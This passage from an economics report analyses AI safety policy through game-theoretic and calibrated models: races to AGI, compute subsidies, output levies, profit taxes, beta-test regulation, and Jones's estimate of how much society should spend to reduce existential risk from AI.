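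The models also differ in when the companies bargain. In Laufer and colleagues' model, the developer and the specialist fix their shares of revenue before either invests, so a developer that does less keeps its full share and leaves the cost to the specialist. In Tsoy's model, the provider and the agency negotiate the fee after the provider has invested. An agency that expects to spend more on safety then pays a lower fee, so the provider bears part of the cost of its own neglect. Whether weak standards would backfire in practice depends partly on which kind of contract is more common and on whether businesses would fix an unsafe model without a legal duty.

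Setting standards for both companies can avoid the problem. In the same example, the regulator could require the developer to reach 0.50 and the specialist to reach 1.00. Each company then adds 0.50, safety doubles, and each company's profit rises from 0.1875 to 0.25. Without the rules, each company pays the full cost of its own safety work but receives only half of the revenue from it, so both do too little. They could not solve this by promising each other to do more, because the specialist would earn more by breaking its promise once the developer had invested. Laufer and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why some AI companies ask for regulation.

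The developer in this model gains from safety only through sales. As in Tsoy's model, nobody is trying to prevent a catastrophe, and no competitor is about to release a better AI system first.

### Dividing resources between speed and safety

Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues study firms that compete to be the first to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Speed improves its chance of winning, while safety lowers the risk that AGI causes an existential disaster, which would harm every firm regardless of which one caused it.

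If the same total resources are spread across more firms, the firms together spend more on speed and less on safety. AGI arrives sooner, and a disaster is more likely when it does. Once the number of firms passes a critical level, each firm's expected value from AGI turns from positive to negative, but firms race anyway. Dziuda explained why to UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where she and Bueno de Mesquita work. A firm that stays out still suffers if another firm causes a disaster, so it may as well take part and hope to win.

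Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner. The extra resources can lower the risk of disaster when there are fewer firms than the critical number, but they raise it when there are more.

A small example reproduces this pattern. Suppose each firm spends a share *x* of its resources on speed and the rest on safety, and all firms choose *x* at the same time. A firm with resources R has a chance R*x* per year of reaching AGI, and if it gets there first, the chance of disaster is *x*. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner and 0 to the others, while a disaster is worth −1 to every firm. Firms discount the future at a rate of 1 per year. The table shows the risk of disaster when each firm has resources of 1 and when each has 10.

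| Number of firms | Risk with resources of 1 | Risk with resources of 10 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 23.9% | 21.4% |
| 3 | 25.0% | 25.0% |
| 6 | 27.4% | 29.1% |

The critical number of firms in this example is three. With two firms, each expects to gain from the race. Extra resources bring the outcome closer, so the firms discount it less and the race is worth more to them today. A firm that rushes to win gives up the chance to win later with a safer system, which is now worth more. Both firms therefore spend a larger share of their resources on safety.

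With six firms, the race has a negative expected value for each firm. Extra resources bring the expected loss closer, which makes it weigh more heavily, so a quick win looks better than waiting and risking a disaster caused by another firm. With three firms, the race has an expected value of zero, so bringing it closer makes no difference.

The example also shows why a firm would stay in a race that it expects to leave it worse off. With six firms and resources of 1 each, a firm's expected loss is 0.09, but it would be 0.16 if the firm stopped spending on speed while the other five continued. As predicted, risk also rises when a fixed total of resources is spread across more firms. Two firms that share resources of 2 choose a risk of 23.9 percent, and six firms that share the same amount choose 26.2 percent.

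Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that firms' efforts at caution are strategic complements, so a firm can gain by credibly committing to slower and safer development because its competitors should then slow down as well. But the response may be small. In the two-firm example, if one firm cuts its speed share from 23.9 to 15 percent, the other cuts its own only to 23.2 percent.

A government could make a similar commitment by funding its own AGI project and putting safety first. According to UChicago Harris, such a project could provide a safer route to the technology and make private competitors more cautious. Private caution would then rise with public spending, the opposite of crowding out. But this works only if the public project is a serious competitor, because private firms have no reason to slow down for a project with no chance of winning.

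Another race model, *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), finds that fear of a larger catastrophe does not slow the race. Every player suffers the catastrophe whoever causes it, so the loss cancels out of the condition that determines when players deploy AGI. The loss does not cancel in the small example above, because a firm can lower the risk attached to its own victory by spending more on safety. If the loss from a disaster doubled, each firm in that example would spend a smaller share on speed.

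### The price of computing power

*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models a race in which developers simultaneously choose how much computing power to buy and how to divide it between performance and safety. A developer's chance of winning equals its share of total performance. The winner receives a fixed prize unless there is a disaster, in which case there is no prize and every developer bears a cost.

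If a developer uses X_p units of computing power for performance and X_s for safety, its performance is

p = B·X_p^β

and its safety is

s = A·X_s^α·p^(−θ).

A and B measure how productive the developer is at each kind of work, while α and β set how quickly results improve with more computing power. θ measures how much harder it becomes to make a model safe as the model becomes more capable. If θ is 1, doubling performance halves safety unless the developer spends more on safety. The probability that a developer avoids causing a disaster is s/(1 + s). Every developer can independently cause a disaster in the main version of the model, but only the winner can in the other version.

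When the developers are identical, more expensive computing power raises safety only if θ is greater than α/β. A higher price makes developers do less work on both safety and capability. Less safety work makes a disaster more likely, but a less capable model is easier to make safe, and θ determines which effect is larger.

Suppose α and β are both 0.5, so that the threshold for θ is 1. A developer that halves its computing power for both purposes reduces its performance by 29 percent. If θ is 2, its safety *s* rises by 41 percent, which would raise an 80 percent chance of avoiding a disaster to 85 percent. If θ is 0.5, *s* falls by 16 percent, and the same 80 percent chance would drop to 77 percent. The threshold stays the same even if developers also change how they divide their computing power.

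The policy conclusion therefore depends on a technical fact about AI that Jensen and colleagues do not estimate. They assume that performance and safety both improve with computing power according to a power law. They could draw on many experiments for performance, but far less research existed on safety in early 2023, when their paper came out.

Whether extra resources help depends on the number of firms in Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues' model, and on technology in Jensen and colleagues' model. These results can both be right. In the small race above, a firm that spends ten times as much but divides it the same way is exactly as safe as before, which corresponds to θ = α/β. The number of firms then matters because of timing, which Jensen and colleagues leave out. In a real race, both mechanisms could operate at once.

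A subsidy that makes computing power cheaper for one developer may reduce safety at first, if θ is not too low. As the subsidy becomes very large, the chance of avoiding a disaster approaches 100 percent, because the other developers can hardly compete and the favoured one can spend heavily on safety instead of concentrating on performance. A government that tried a modest subsidy and saw safety fall could wrongly conclude that a larger one would reduce it further.

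This result depends on the prize being fixed. If a more capable AI system were valuable even without competitors, the subsidised developer would have a reason to keep spending on performance. In the theoretical model, developers also cannot enter or leave the race. A government would need a very large subsidy to make the other developers uncompetitive, and it would in effect be choosing a monopolist.

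Jensen and colleagues consider two developers, one of which is more careful because it expects to lose more from a disaster. Under many of the parameter values they tried, a moderate subsidy produced more safety when it went to the less careful developer. The less careful developer has less need to hurry once it is ahead, and the careful one does not cut many corners to catch up. If the careful developer receives the subsidy, the other may cut safety sharply to stay competitive. Public money for one developer can therefore lower another's safety spending even when neither is free-riding.

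Jensen and colleagues could not solve their model with algebra, so they computed the outcome for many combinations of values and accepted a claim if it held in every case they tested. Their findings may not hold for combinations they did not test.

### Why some models predict substitutes and others complements

The table compares how one party responds when another increases its safety effort.

| Model | Parties | Response to another's extra safety effort |
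|---|---|---|
| Tsoy | Provider and its business customers | Customers cut back one-for-one until they invest nothing |
| Laufer and colleagues, without a standard | Developer and specialist | Specialist does not respond |
| Laufer and colleagues, with a standard that forces the specialist to do more | Developer and specialist | Specialist cuts back one-for-one |
| Jensen and colleagues | Competing developers | Depends on who can cause a disaster and on θ |
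| Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues | Competing firms | Competitors become more cautious |

Efforts are substitutes when they go into the same product and someone needs that product to reach a certain level of safety. That level is set by the customers' own costs in Tsoy's model and by the law in the model by Laufer and colleagues. Once the provider or developer has done part of the work, the others have less left to do. Competing developers work on separate products, but one developer's safety effort still changes how much the others have to fear from losing the race.

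In the model by Jensen and colleagues, developers' incentives depend heavily on the source of the danger. Suppose only the winner can cause a disaster, a disaster costs each developer as much as the prize is worth, and a developer has a 90 percent chance of avoiding disaster if it wins. If its competitor's chance is only 50 percent, winning is better than losing by 1.3 times the value of the prize, because losing would expose the developer to a reckless winner. If the competitor's chance rises to 90 percent, the difference falls to 0.9 times the prize. The developer then has less reason to hurry, so its competitor's caution encourages its own.

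If either developer can cause a disaster regardless of who wins, a safer competitor makes winning more valuable because the winner is more likely to survive to enjoy the prize. It also makes a developer's own safety work more valuable. In the payoff formula, raising the competitor's chance of avoiding disaster from 50 to 90 percent changes these incentives as much as a 44 percent cut in the price of computing power. The developer then has reason to buy more computing power both to win and to improve safety, and θ again affects whether its model ends up safer. Competitors' safety efforts can therefore be substitutes even in a race, although no developer is relying on another to do its safety work.

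The effect of public spending on private safety efforts depends on what the government funds. If it pays for safety work on a developer's own model, it contributes to the same product, as Tsoy's provider does for its customers, so the developer may spend less on safety. Private developers may instead become more careful if the government enters the race with a careful project of its own.

Tsoy's agencies keep what they save on safety as profit, but a developer in a race with fixed resources may spend it on speed. Suppose free public testing removes a fifth of the disaster risk at any given speed in the two-firm race with resources of 1 each. The firms respond by raising the share of resources they spend on speed from 23.9 to 29.6 percent. This undoes 96 percent of the improvement, and the risk falls only from 23.9 to 23.7 percent. If the testing instead removes a flat five percentage points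 of risk, the firms undo 41 percent of the improvement. The loss from displacement therefore depends heavily on how the public work reduces risk, even within the same race.

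## What theory says a levy on AI output would do

An output levy can affect safety in three ways. It makes AI services more expensive, so people use them less, which reduces any risk that grows with use. It raises money that a government can spend on safety work. It can also reward developers for making their own systems safer, but only if the rate is lower for safer systems.

Suppose a single developer sells q units of access to an AI model at a price of a − q per unit. Each unit costs m to supply, and a − m is 10. Training the model adds a fixed cost, F, of 16. Without a levy, the developer maximizes profit by selling 5 units, earning 25 before the fixed cost and 9 after. A levy of 2 per unit reduces its sales to 4 units.

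Let s be a developer's own safety level, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (no risk), and suppose each unit it sells causes outsiders an expected harm of 2(1 − s). Under a flat levy of 2 per unit, a developer that sells 4 units pays 8 whatever its safety level, so raising s by 0.1 does not reduce its bill. If the levy is 2(1 − s) per unit instead, the same increase reduces the bill by 0.8.

How much the developer then raises s depends on the cost of safety. The table is based on the assumptions that a safety level of s costs 9s² and that customers don't care about harm to outsiders.

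| | No levy | Flat levy of 2 | Levy of 2(1 − s) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer's safety, s | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Units sold | 5 | 4 | 4.5 |
| Harm to outsiders | 10 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Levy revenue | 0 | 8 | 4.5 |
| Developer's profit | 9 | 0 | 2 |

The flat levy reduces harm by a fifth, entirely by lowering sales. The safety-linked levy reduces harm by more than half and leaves the developer better off, but it raises only slightly more than half as much money as the flat levy. A government that relied on the safety-linked levy to fund its safety institute would lose revenue as developers became safer.

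A safety-linked rate also requires someone to measure s. That may be feasible for common failures, such as how often a model complies with harmful requests, but it is much harder for rare catastrophes. Developers would also concentrate on whatever the official test measured.

Some risks hardly depend on sales. A per-token levy taxes a student's essay questions at the same rate as a criminal's request for help with a weapon. A model could also be stolen, or cause an accident during internal testing, before it earns any revenue.

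Lower sales can also be a loss in themselves. If each unit harms outsiders by 2, the best level of sales for society in this example is 8 units, where the last customer values the service at its cost plus the harm. The single seller already restricts sales to 5 to keep the price high, so a levy that cuts them to 4 moves sales further from the best level. The textbook rule that a corrective tax should equal the harm assumes a competitive market. When a few developers dominate, the best flat rate is lower and may be zero.

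### How a flat levy can make AI less safe

In practice, customers do care about some kinds of safety. Suppose they will pay 2s more per unit for a model with safety level s. Without a levy, the developer chooses a safety level of 0.625 and sells 5.6 units. A flat levy of 2 reduces its sales to 4.5 units and its safety level to 0.5, because it has fewer sales over which to recover the cost of safety work. Sales fall by a fifth, but harm per unit rises by a third, so total harm to outsiders rises from 4.2 to 4.5.

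In this example, a small levy raises total harm only if the developer's safety starts above 0.5. A developer that takes few precautions has few to cut, so the fall in sales lowers harm by more than the cut in precautions raises it.

A similar mechanism appears in Tsoy's model of an AI provider and the businesses that use its chatbot. Total safety investment stays the same or falls when the unit cost of using AI rises. This cost includes the computing power the provider needs for each token. Tsoy does not model a levy, but a charge per token would enter the formulas in the same place, which suggests it would have the same effect.

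The size of the effect depends on the gap between the most that any customer would pay and the cost of serving one. In the earlier example with travel agencies, each agency wanted a total safety of 10, and the provider's data supplied 5. If accidents become rarer in direct proportion to safety data, a levy that reduced this gap by a fifth would lower each agency's target to 8.9. The provider would invest as much as before, and each agency would add 3.9 instead of 5. If the agencies had already stopped investing, the provider would cut its own investment.

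A fixed annual fee would avoid this problem, because a developer pays the same fee however much it sells. But it would burden small developers most, and it would not reduce use unless it drove some of them out of the market.

In a race between developers, a levy on the winner's revenue could raise or lower safety, depending partly on technology. Jensen and colleagues study the price of computing power rather than a charge on sales, but their payoff formula can be used for both. Taking a fifth of the winner's prize changes developers' incentives exactly as if computing power were 25 percent more expensive and the losses from a disaster were 25 percent larger. More expensive computing power lowers safety unless models become much harder to make safe as they grow more capable. But *Subsidies/taxes for safety-conscious actors*, an essay in the same online series on modelling AI governance as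 the one on competing managers, finds that developers choose more safety as their losses from a disaster rise.

The essay also supports Jensen and colleagues' finding that cheaper computing power often improves safety more when it goes to the less careful developer. The exceptions include some cases in which the careful developer is also better at building capable models. They also find an exception when one developer believes that safety is much harder to achieve than its competitors do, in which case subsidising that developer usually makes a disaster less likely.

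These findings are a reason not to give a developer a lower levy rate merely for its reputation. They do not show whether a safety-linked rate would work, because a developer in the race models pays the same price for computing power regardless of how it behaves. Under a safety-linked levy, a careless developer could lower its rate by becoming safer.

### What happens to the money

Spending levy revenue on safety raises total safety by less than the public effort it pays for. In the earlier example with two developers and a government, the government supplies an effort of 0.40 and each developer 0.10, for a total of 0.60. Suppose a law requires the government to use levy revenue to raise its effort to 0.55. Each developer then cuts its effort to 0.075, which offsets a third of the government's increase, so total safety rises only to 0.70.

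Even this gain may disappear unless the law stops the government from cutting its existing safety budget. The government chose an effort of 0.40 because further effort would have cost it more than it gained, and this is true wherever the money comes from. That effort costs 0.32, so if an earmarked levy raises 0.32, the finance ministry can take the same amount out of the existing safety budget and spend it on something else. The levy then pays for all public safety work, but total safety stays at 0.60.

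Earmarking alone makes a difference only when the levy raises more than the government would have spent anyway. For a smaller levy, the law would also have to stop the government from cutting its existing budget. An effort of 0.55 costs 0.61, almost twice the original cost.

The extra spending may not be worthwhile even if the rule works. In the example, the combined net gain of the government and the developers falls from 2.16 to 2.10, because the government pays steeply rising costs while the developers abandon cheaper work. The spending is worthwhile only if it also benefits other people, such as residents of other countries, whose combined stake is at least 1.6. Using the money to pay part of the developers' safety costs, as in the earlier cost-sharing example, would raise safety more cheaply.

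The effect of a levy also depends on who ultimately pays it. In the earlier budget example, $20 million of public safety spending displaced $20 million of private spending when the developers paid the tax, and $13.3 million when outside taxpayers did. If the developers and their customers each paid half of a levy that raised the same $20 million, the public spending would displace $16.7 million of private spending, and total safety spending would rise by $3.3 million.

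Public spending on work that developers do not do at all would not displace any of their own spending. Basic safety research is a good candidate, and *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* describes public grants as essential for it.

### How high the rate can go

A developer will not stay in a market where it expects to lose money. This participation constraint sets an upper limit on the levy. In the example with a single seller, a levy of t leaves the developer with a − q − m − t on each unit. It does best to sell

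q = (a − m − t)/2

units, and its profit is then

(a − m − t)²/4 − F.

Profit reaches zero when a − m − t equals 2√F, so the highest levy the developer can pay is

t = a − m − 2√F.

With a − m = 10 and F = 16, the limit is 2. The developer sells 4 units, and the government collects 8.

A government that ignored the fixed cost would set a much higher rate of 5, where its revenue, t(10 − t)/2, peaks at 12.5. At that rate, the developer would earn only 6.25 towards its fixed cost of 16, so it would leave the market and the government would collect nothing. The highest rate at which the developer can cover its fixed cost is below the revenue-maximising rate whenever the fixed cost is above (a − m)²/16, or 6.25 here. Companies that spend heavily on training before they make a sale are likely to be in this position.

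Even at the limit of 2, the levy costs the private sector more than it raises. The developer loses all of its profit of 9, and customers lose another 4.5 through higher prices and lower use, while the government collects 8. The levy is worthwhile only if it, or the spending it funds, prevents harm of at least 5.5, the difference between private losses and revenue.

If a developer keeps its prices and sales the same, the highest levy on revenue it can pay without making a loss equals its profit margin, which is profit divided by revenue. A developer with revenue of $20 billion and costs of $19 billion has a margin of 5 percent. A levy of 6 percent would cost it $1.2 billion and turn its profit of $1 billion into a loss of $200 million.

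The margin has to include the cost of training new models, because a developer can make money on every token it sells and still lose money overall. By this calculation, a developer that already makes a loss cannot pay any levy, so it is important to know how developers' prices, expected profits and competitors change the limit.

### Prices, future profits and competitors

Pass-through, the share of a levy that customers pay through higher prices, is 50 percent in the example, so the single seller responds to a levy of 2 by raising its price by 1. This helps the seller only slightly. It can break even with a levy of up to 2, compared with 1.8 if it kept its price and sales the same. It had already chosen its most profitable price, so raising the price loses it almost as much from lower sales as it gains from charging the remaining customers more.

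Developers gain more from raising prices when their competitors pay the levy too. Suppose two developers, each with fixed costs of 4, sell the same service and decide how much to sell. Without a levy, each sells 3.33 units and makes a profit of 7.1. If prices and sales stayed the same, each could pay a levy of at most 2.1 per unit without making a loss. But the levy leads both to sell less, which raises the market price, so each can pay up to 4 per unit. Customers bear two thirds of the levy through the higher price.

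If only one of the developers has to pay, its limit is 2 instead of 4. At that rate, its sales fall from 3.33 units to 2, while its competitor's rise from 3.33 to 4, which replaces half of the lost sales. Total harm goes up if the competitor's service causes more than twice as much harm per unit as the paying developer's.

A levy on developers headquartered in one country gives them a reason to move. In the single-seller example, if the developer could make a profit of 5 elsewhere after paying to relocate, the highest levy it would accept at home would fall from 2 to about 0.8. A levy on sales to customers in the country, wherever the developer is headquartered, avoids this problem. The developer could still stop serving the country, but it would lose those customers.

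The same levy can affect unequal developers very differently. Suppose one of the two competitors has a fixed cost of 1 instead of 4. At a levy of 4, both stay in the market and the government collects 16. A slightly higher rate drives out the developer with the higher fixed cost. Revenue then falls to about 12, and the remaining developer's profit rises from 3 to about 8. A company with a lower fixed cost than its competitor could therefore have a commercial reason to support a high levy. Some race models predict more caution when there are fewer firms, so losing a competitor may not reduce safety, but it could leave customers with a monopoly.

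Developers may also accept losses now because they expect profits later. If staying in the market gives the single seller future profits worth 7, it will accept a loss of up to 7 today, which raises the limit from 2 to 4. This reasoning applies to a temporary levy, but a permanent one would also reduce the future profits that make staying worthwhile.

Once a developer has trained its model, it cannot recover the training cost by leaving. It will keep selling that model at any levy below 10, because each sale still brings in more than it costs. A government could then charge 5 and collect the maximum of 12.5, but only until the model became outdated. A developer that expected this would not train another one. So a government that wants lasting revenue has to convince developers that it won't raise the rate after they invest.

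### Taxing profits instead

A tax on profits avoids most of these difficulties if the aim is only to raise money. In the example, the developer, as the single seller, makes a profit of 9 before tax. A profit tax of 89 percent would raise 8, the same as the highest levy, and leave the developer with 1. The developer would still sell 5 units at the same price, because the choice that maximizes its profit before tax also maximizes its profit after tax. If it can deduct its safety costs from taxable profit, its safety spending stays the same too.

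For the same reason, a profit tax does not directly reduce risk. It neither lowers use nor rewards developers for preventing harm to outsiders. A government that wanted both effects could combine a safety-linked levy with a tax on profits.

Real profit taxes are less neutral than this example suggests. In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood distinguish the normal return on capital, the minimum that makes an investment worthwhile, from economic rents, which are any returns above that. A tax discourages investment if it falls on the normal return, but not if it falls only on rents. In theory, a cash-flow tax falls only on rents. It lets a company deduct the full cost of an investment immediately, but not the interest.

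A cash-flow tax has to treat gains and losses alike, which governments find difficult. Suppose a developer spends $10 billion on a model that has a one-in-four chance of earning $48 billion and otherwise earns nothing. Its expected earnings are $12 billion, so the project is worth $2 billion before tax. If the government takes half of any profit but gives no relief for losses, expected earnings after tax fall to $7.25 billion and the developer abandons the project. If the government also pays for half of any loss, the project is still worth $1 billion and goes ahead. Korinek and Lockwood also warn that high profits may be compensation for risk rather than rents. A tax authority that sees only the successful developer's $38 billion profit could easily mistake all of it for rent.

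A profit tax may also raise nothing for years if developers keep making losses, while an output levy raises money from the first sale. But a loss-making developer would have to pay the levy from its investors' money or raise its prices to cover it.

Korinek and Lockwood see a role for taxes on tokens if AI greatly reduces earnings from work, and therefore income tax revenue. They would tax only final consumers, through existing sales or value added taxes, because taxing businesses' use of AI would distort how they produce goods and services. They consider how to raise revenue and leave aside the harm that AI may cause. A levy meant to correct for that harm would also have to cover business use wherever it puts outsiders at risk.

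### When developers and regulators disagree about risk

A corrective tax can fail even when a developer could easily afford it. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) studies a developer that is more optimistic about its product than the regulator is. The developer can release an AI system to everyone at once or start with a beta test on a limited number of users. A larger test is more likely to show how harmful the system is, but it exposes more people to the harm. After the test, the developer can expand the release or withdraw the system. The paper cites Anthropic's restricted release of its Claude Mythos model in April 2026 as a recent example of such a test.

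One possible tax makes the developer pay for harm after it happens. This works if the developer and society agree about the risk, because the developer's expected tax then equals the expected harm. Suppose a system is worth 10 to each user, and society expects it to cause other people harm of 12 per user. A developer that shares this belief would not release it. A developer that expects the harm to be only 4 would release it, since it expects to gain 6 per user after paying the tax.

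The regulator could instead charge its own estimate of 12 in advance. This would stop the optimistic developer from releasing the system to everyone, but the developer might still run too large a test. It thinks the test will probably show that the system is safe, so it expects more benefit from the results than society does. In the model, if the chance of learning something rises with the square root of the number of users, a developer that expects 50 percent more benefit for the same cost runs a test 2.25 times as large.

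The regulator could correct for this by adjusting the tax, but it would need to know what the developer believes. If more pessimistic developers paid less, every developer would have a reason to pretend to be pessimistic. A single rate per user, set for the average developer, leads some developers to test on too many people and others on too few.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose that the regulator limit the number of users in the test and then decide from the results whether to allow a wider release. This produces the best outcome in their model even if the regulator doesn't know the developer's beliefs. Every developer in the model would choose a larger test than the regulator wants, so the same limit works for all.

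Their result still allows some taxes. After the test, the regulator could charge nothing for a beneficial system and take the whole price of a harmful one. It could also control the size of the test by taxing a developer more than its entire revenue for choosing the wrong size. Such taxes would in practice be bans, and the regulator would need the same information to set them as to set the limits directly. The economist Joshua Gans concluded in 2025 that taxes on expected harm could work even when the harm is uncertain, but in his model developers had no private beliefs about the risk.

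Limited liability is another problem, because a company cannot pay for damage far beyond its means. Guerreiro and colleagues model this by assuming that a developer's tax cannot exceed its revenue. Suppose a system earns 10 per user and has a 1 percent chance of causing harm of 2,000 per user, so the expected harm is 20. If the developer pays only after an accident, its expected bill is 0.1 per user and it releases the system. If the regulator charges for expected harm in advance, the tax takes all of the revenue and the developer has no reason to release the system widely. The developer may still test it on too many people, since the tax on the test cannot exceed the test's revenue, but limiting the test and requiring approval still works.

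A tax that drives a developer out does no damage in this model, because the developer's revenue equals the full benefit to its users, so it withdraws only when the expected harm exceeds that benefit. The single seller with a fixed cost of 16 earns less than the full benefit to its customers, so a tax can drive it out even when its product does more good than harm. Suppose each unit it sells causes harm of 3. A tax of 3 is above the seller's limit of 2, so it leaves the market. Without the tax, customers would have gained 12.5, the developer would have gained 9, and outsiders would have lost 15. The tax therefore eliminates a product worth 6.5 to society. A government would do better here to choose a lower rate or require specific precautions.

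Guerreiro and colleagues conclude that liability for actual harm works well when developers know much more about the risks than regulators, the two sides mostly agree, and courts can make developers pay. Testing and approval work better when the two sides disagree, when damage could exceed what a company can pay, or when harm is hard to trace to a particular system. They associate the United States more with liability and the European Union more with testing and bans.

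Their paper has not been peer reviewed, and its case for testing depends on defining the best outcome by the regulator's beliefs. An overly pessimistic regulator would therefore block useful systems, and this would count as a success in the model. A limited trial may reveal common problems but miss a rare catastrophe. The model also has only one developer, so it leaves out the pressure to release a system before a competitor does.

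### Corrective taxes in a race

Qi (2026), in *Optimal Release Timing of AI Systems*, considers two developers deciding when to release a model. Quality improves with time, and better models cause less harm. The first to release wins a larger share of the market, so each has a reason to release just before the other. Qi tests a tax equal to the harm a model causes, so the tax falls as quality improves.

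In the main numerical example, the first developer to release gets 70 percent of the market. Both developers release at time 0.38 without the tax and at 0.78 with it, while the best time for society is 2.64. The tax closes 54 percent of the gap in social welfare with less than a fifth of the delay needed to reach that best time, because the earliest improvements prevent the most harm. The tax makes developers take the harm into account, but they still try to release first.

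In Qi's formula, a developer with a smaller market share also pays less tax, although the harm is no smaller. Charging each developer for the full harm would delay release only a little further, to about 0.87.

A flat levy on revenue would not delay release in this model. Taking 10 percent of revenue lowers the rewards for being first and second by the same proportion, so the best time to release stays the same. This follows from Qi's formulas, though the paper does not discuss such a levy. Qi does find that a much slower developer may drop out even without a tax, and a levy would make that more likely.

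Qi suggests combining the tax with a minimum quality standard that an AI model must meet before release. In the theoretical model, however, the right standard alone achieves the best outcome. The tax would matter mainly as a source of revenue, or as a backup if the regulator set the standard too low.

Qi's warning about compulsory waiting periods also applies to the testing and approval that Guerreiro and colleagues recommend. If developers have to freeze a model while a regulator reviews it, they may submit it earlier to avoid falling behind competitors. The public then gets a worse model on the same date. In Qi's example, a waiting period half as long as the original development time leaves society worse off than no policy would. Letting developers improve the model during the review avoids this problem, as does judging the model by its quality rather than by how long it has been held.

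Qi's paper is preliminary and has not been peer reviewed. It assumes that a better AI model is always safer, while in Jensen and colleagues' theoretical model greater capability can make safety harder to achieve. If extra development time makes an AI model more dangerous as well as more useful, delaying its release does not necessarily reduce harm, and a tax that falls as quality rises could reward progress that makes AI more dangerous. The tax rate would then have to depend on a direct measure of safety.

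## Calibrated estimates of how much to spend and who should pay

A calibrated model is a theoretical model that uses numbers meant to describe the real world. Some of these come from data, such as national income, and others from surveys or judgment, such as the chance that AI causes human extinction. The results are only as good as these numbers, and for AI safety they depend most on guesses about how large the danger is and how much of it money can remove.

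### How much society should spend

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.’s Existential Risk?*, estimates the share of national income that society should spend on preventing an AI catastrophe. In the model, a single planner decides for everyone. Society has an income of y and spends x of it on reducing δ(x), a one-time risk that AI kills everybody. People consume the rest, c, and if they survive, the remainder of their lives is worth V. The planner maximizes

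u(c) + (1 − δ(x))βV

where u(c) is the benefit of consumption now and β discounts the future. Spending is at its best level when another dollar would cost people as much in consumption as it would give them in expected future life:

u′(c) = −δ′(x)βV

Here u′(c) is the value of another dollar of consumption, and −δ′(x) is how much another dollar of safety spending lowers the risk.

Jones takes the value of life from US safety regulators, who value preventing one death at about $10 million. At that value, removing a 1 percent risk of death is worth $100,000 to each person, more than a year's GDP per person (about $85,000). Jones also points to the Covid-19 pandemic, when the United States gave up about 4 percent of GDP in response to a disease that killed roughly 0.3 percent of people.

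If s is the share of income that goes to safety, the condition for the best level of spending becomes

s/(1 − s) = effectiveness × risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1 percent. The value of life is measured in years of average consumption, so $10 million is about 180 years. With an effectiveness of 0.01 and a risk of 1 percent, the right-hand side of the formula is 1.8 percent. In slides from July 2025, Jones got the same result with an effectiveness of 0.1 and a risk of 0.1 percent, because the formula depends only on the product of effectiveness and risk. Jones put question marks beside both numbers each time.

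The full model needs a formula for how spending reduces risk:

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

δ₀ is the risk without any spending, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and α sets how quickly spending removes it. Jones tried 10 million combinations of values, drawing each input at random from a uniform distribution.

| Input | Baseline | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction risk without spending | 1% | 0–2% |
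| Share of the risk that money can remove | 50% | 0–100% |
| Share of the removable risk that one year's GDP would remove | 50% | 0–99% |
| Value of a life | $10 million | $5–15 million |
| Years until the danger arrives | 10 | 5–20 |

With the baseline values, the best choice is to spend 15.8 percent of GDP a year for ten years, which lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.67 percent. Across the simulations, the best share of GDP to spend averages 8.1 percent. It is at least 1 percent in 65.1 percent of runs and zero in 33.1 percent. If the range for the risk goes up to 10 percent instead of 2 percent, the average rises to 20.7 percent.

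These figures come from a March 2025 working paper. Gilson (2026), in a Stanford Graduate School of Business article about the research, repeats the average of slightly more than 8 percent and the one third of runs with zero spending. The published chapter's abstract still includes the main conclusion, that spending at least 1 percent of GDP a year is justified in most scenarios, but no simulation figures.

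Some runs give zero because even the first dollar of safety spending may produce less than a dollar of benefit. Each dollar in the formula removes less risk than the one before, so if the first isn't worth spending, neither are the rest. This happens when the risk is very small or when money does little to reduce it. Lowering the removable share from the baseline 50 percent to 10 percent, with everything else unchanged, is enough to make the best level of spending zero.

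### A problem with the arithmetic

The large baseline result is inconsistent with the value of life used to calculate it. In the baseline, spending a whole year's GDP lowers the risk from 1 percent to 0.75 percent. At $10 million per life, that reduction is worth $25,000 to each person, but it costs about $85,000 per person. A planner who cares only about people alive today should refuse to spend that much, yet optimal spending in the model is more than one and a half times as high.

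The reason appears to be that the working paper's formula compares the risk reduction from ten years of spending with the cost of only one year. Solving the formula this way gives exactly 15.8 percent. If the cost of all ten years is included, the best level of spending in the baseline is zero, and only about one in six simulated cases would justify any spending.

The case for large spending then depends on a higher risk or on some concern for future generations. Jones cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers in which the median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. With a risk of 5 percent and the other baseline values, the corrected formula gives spending of about 8 percent of GDP a year. With a risk of 1 percent, it gives about 3 percent if the planner also counts a future population as large as today's, which triples the value of survival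 in Jones's calculation.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, also argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more spending on catastrophic risks, even without counting future generations. Growiec and Prettner, in *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), find that very large spending is best, and that in some cases people would prefer not to develop the technology at all.

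### What the discussants objected to

Danial Lashkari of the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commented on Jones's paper at a National Bureau of Economic Research meeting in July 2025. His *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI’s Existential Risk?”* praises the paper as bold and transparent but doubts the comparison with Covid-19. Doctors could count the deaths from the pandemic, and the cost of staying at home was fairly clear. It is much less clear what an investment in preventing extinction from AI would consist of. Many proposed safety measures would also change how fast companies develop AI, but Jones treats safety spending and AI development as separate decisions.

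Lashkari also questions the surveys behind the risk estimates, because answers about very unlikely events depend heavily on wording and on who chooses to worry about them. Other expert surveys do not necessarily help, because they may define the danger differently. According to *New paper prioritizing risks from AI*, the survey of 272 experts mentioned earlier counted an event as catastrophic if it killed more than a million people, cost more than $100 billion or caused intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. Its probabilities therefore cannot go into Jones's formula as the chance that everyone dies.

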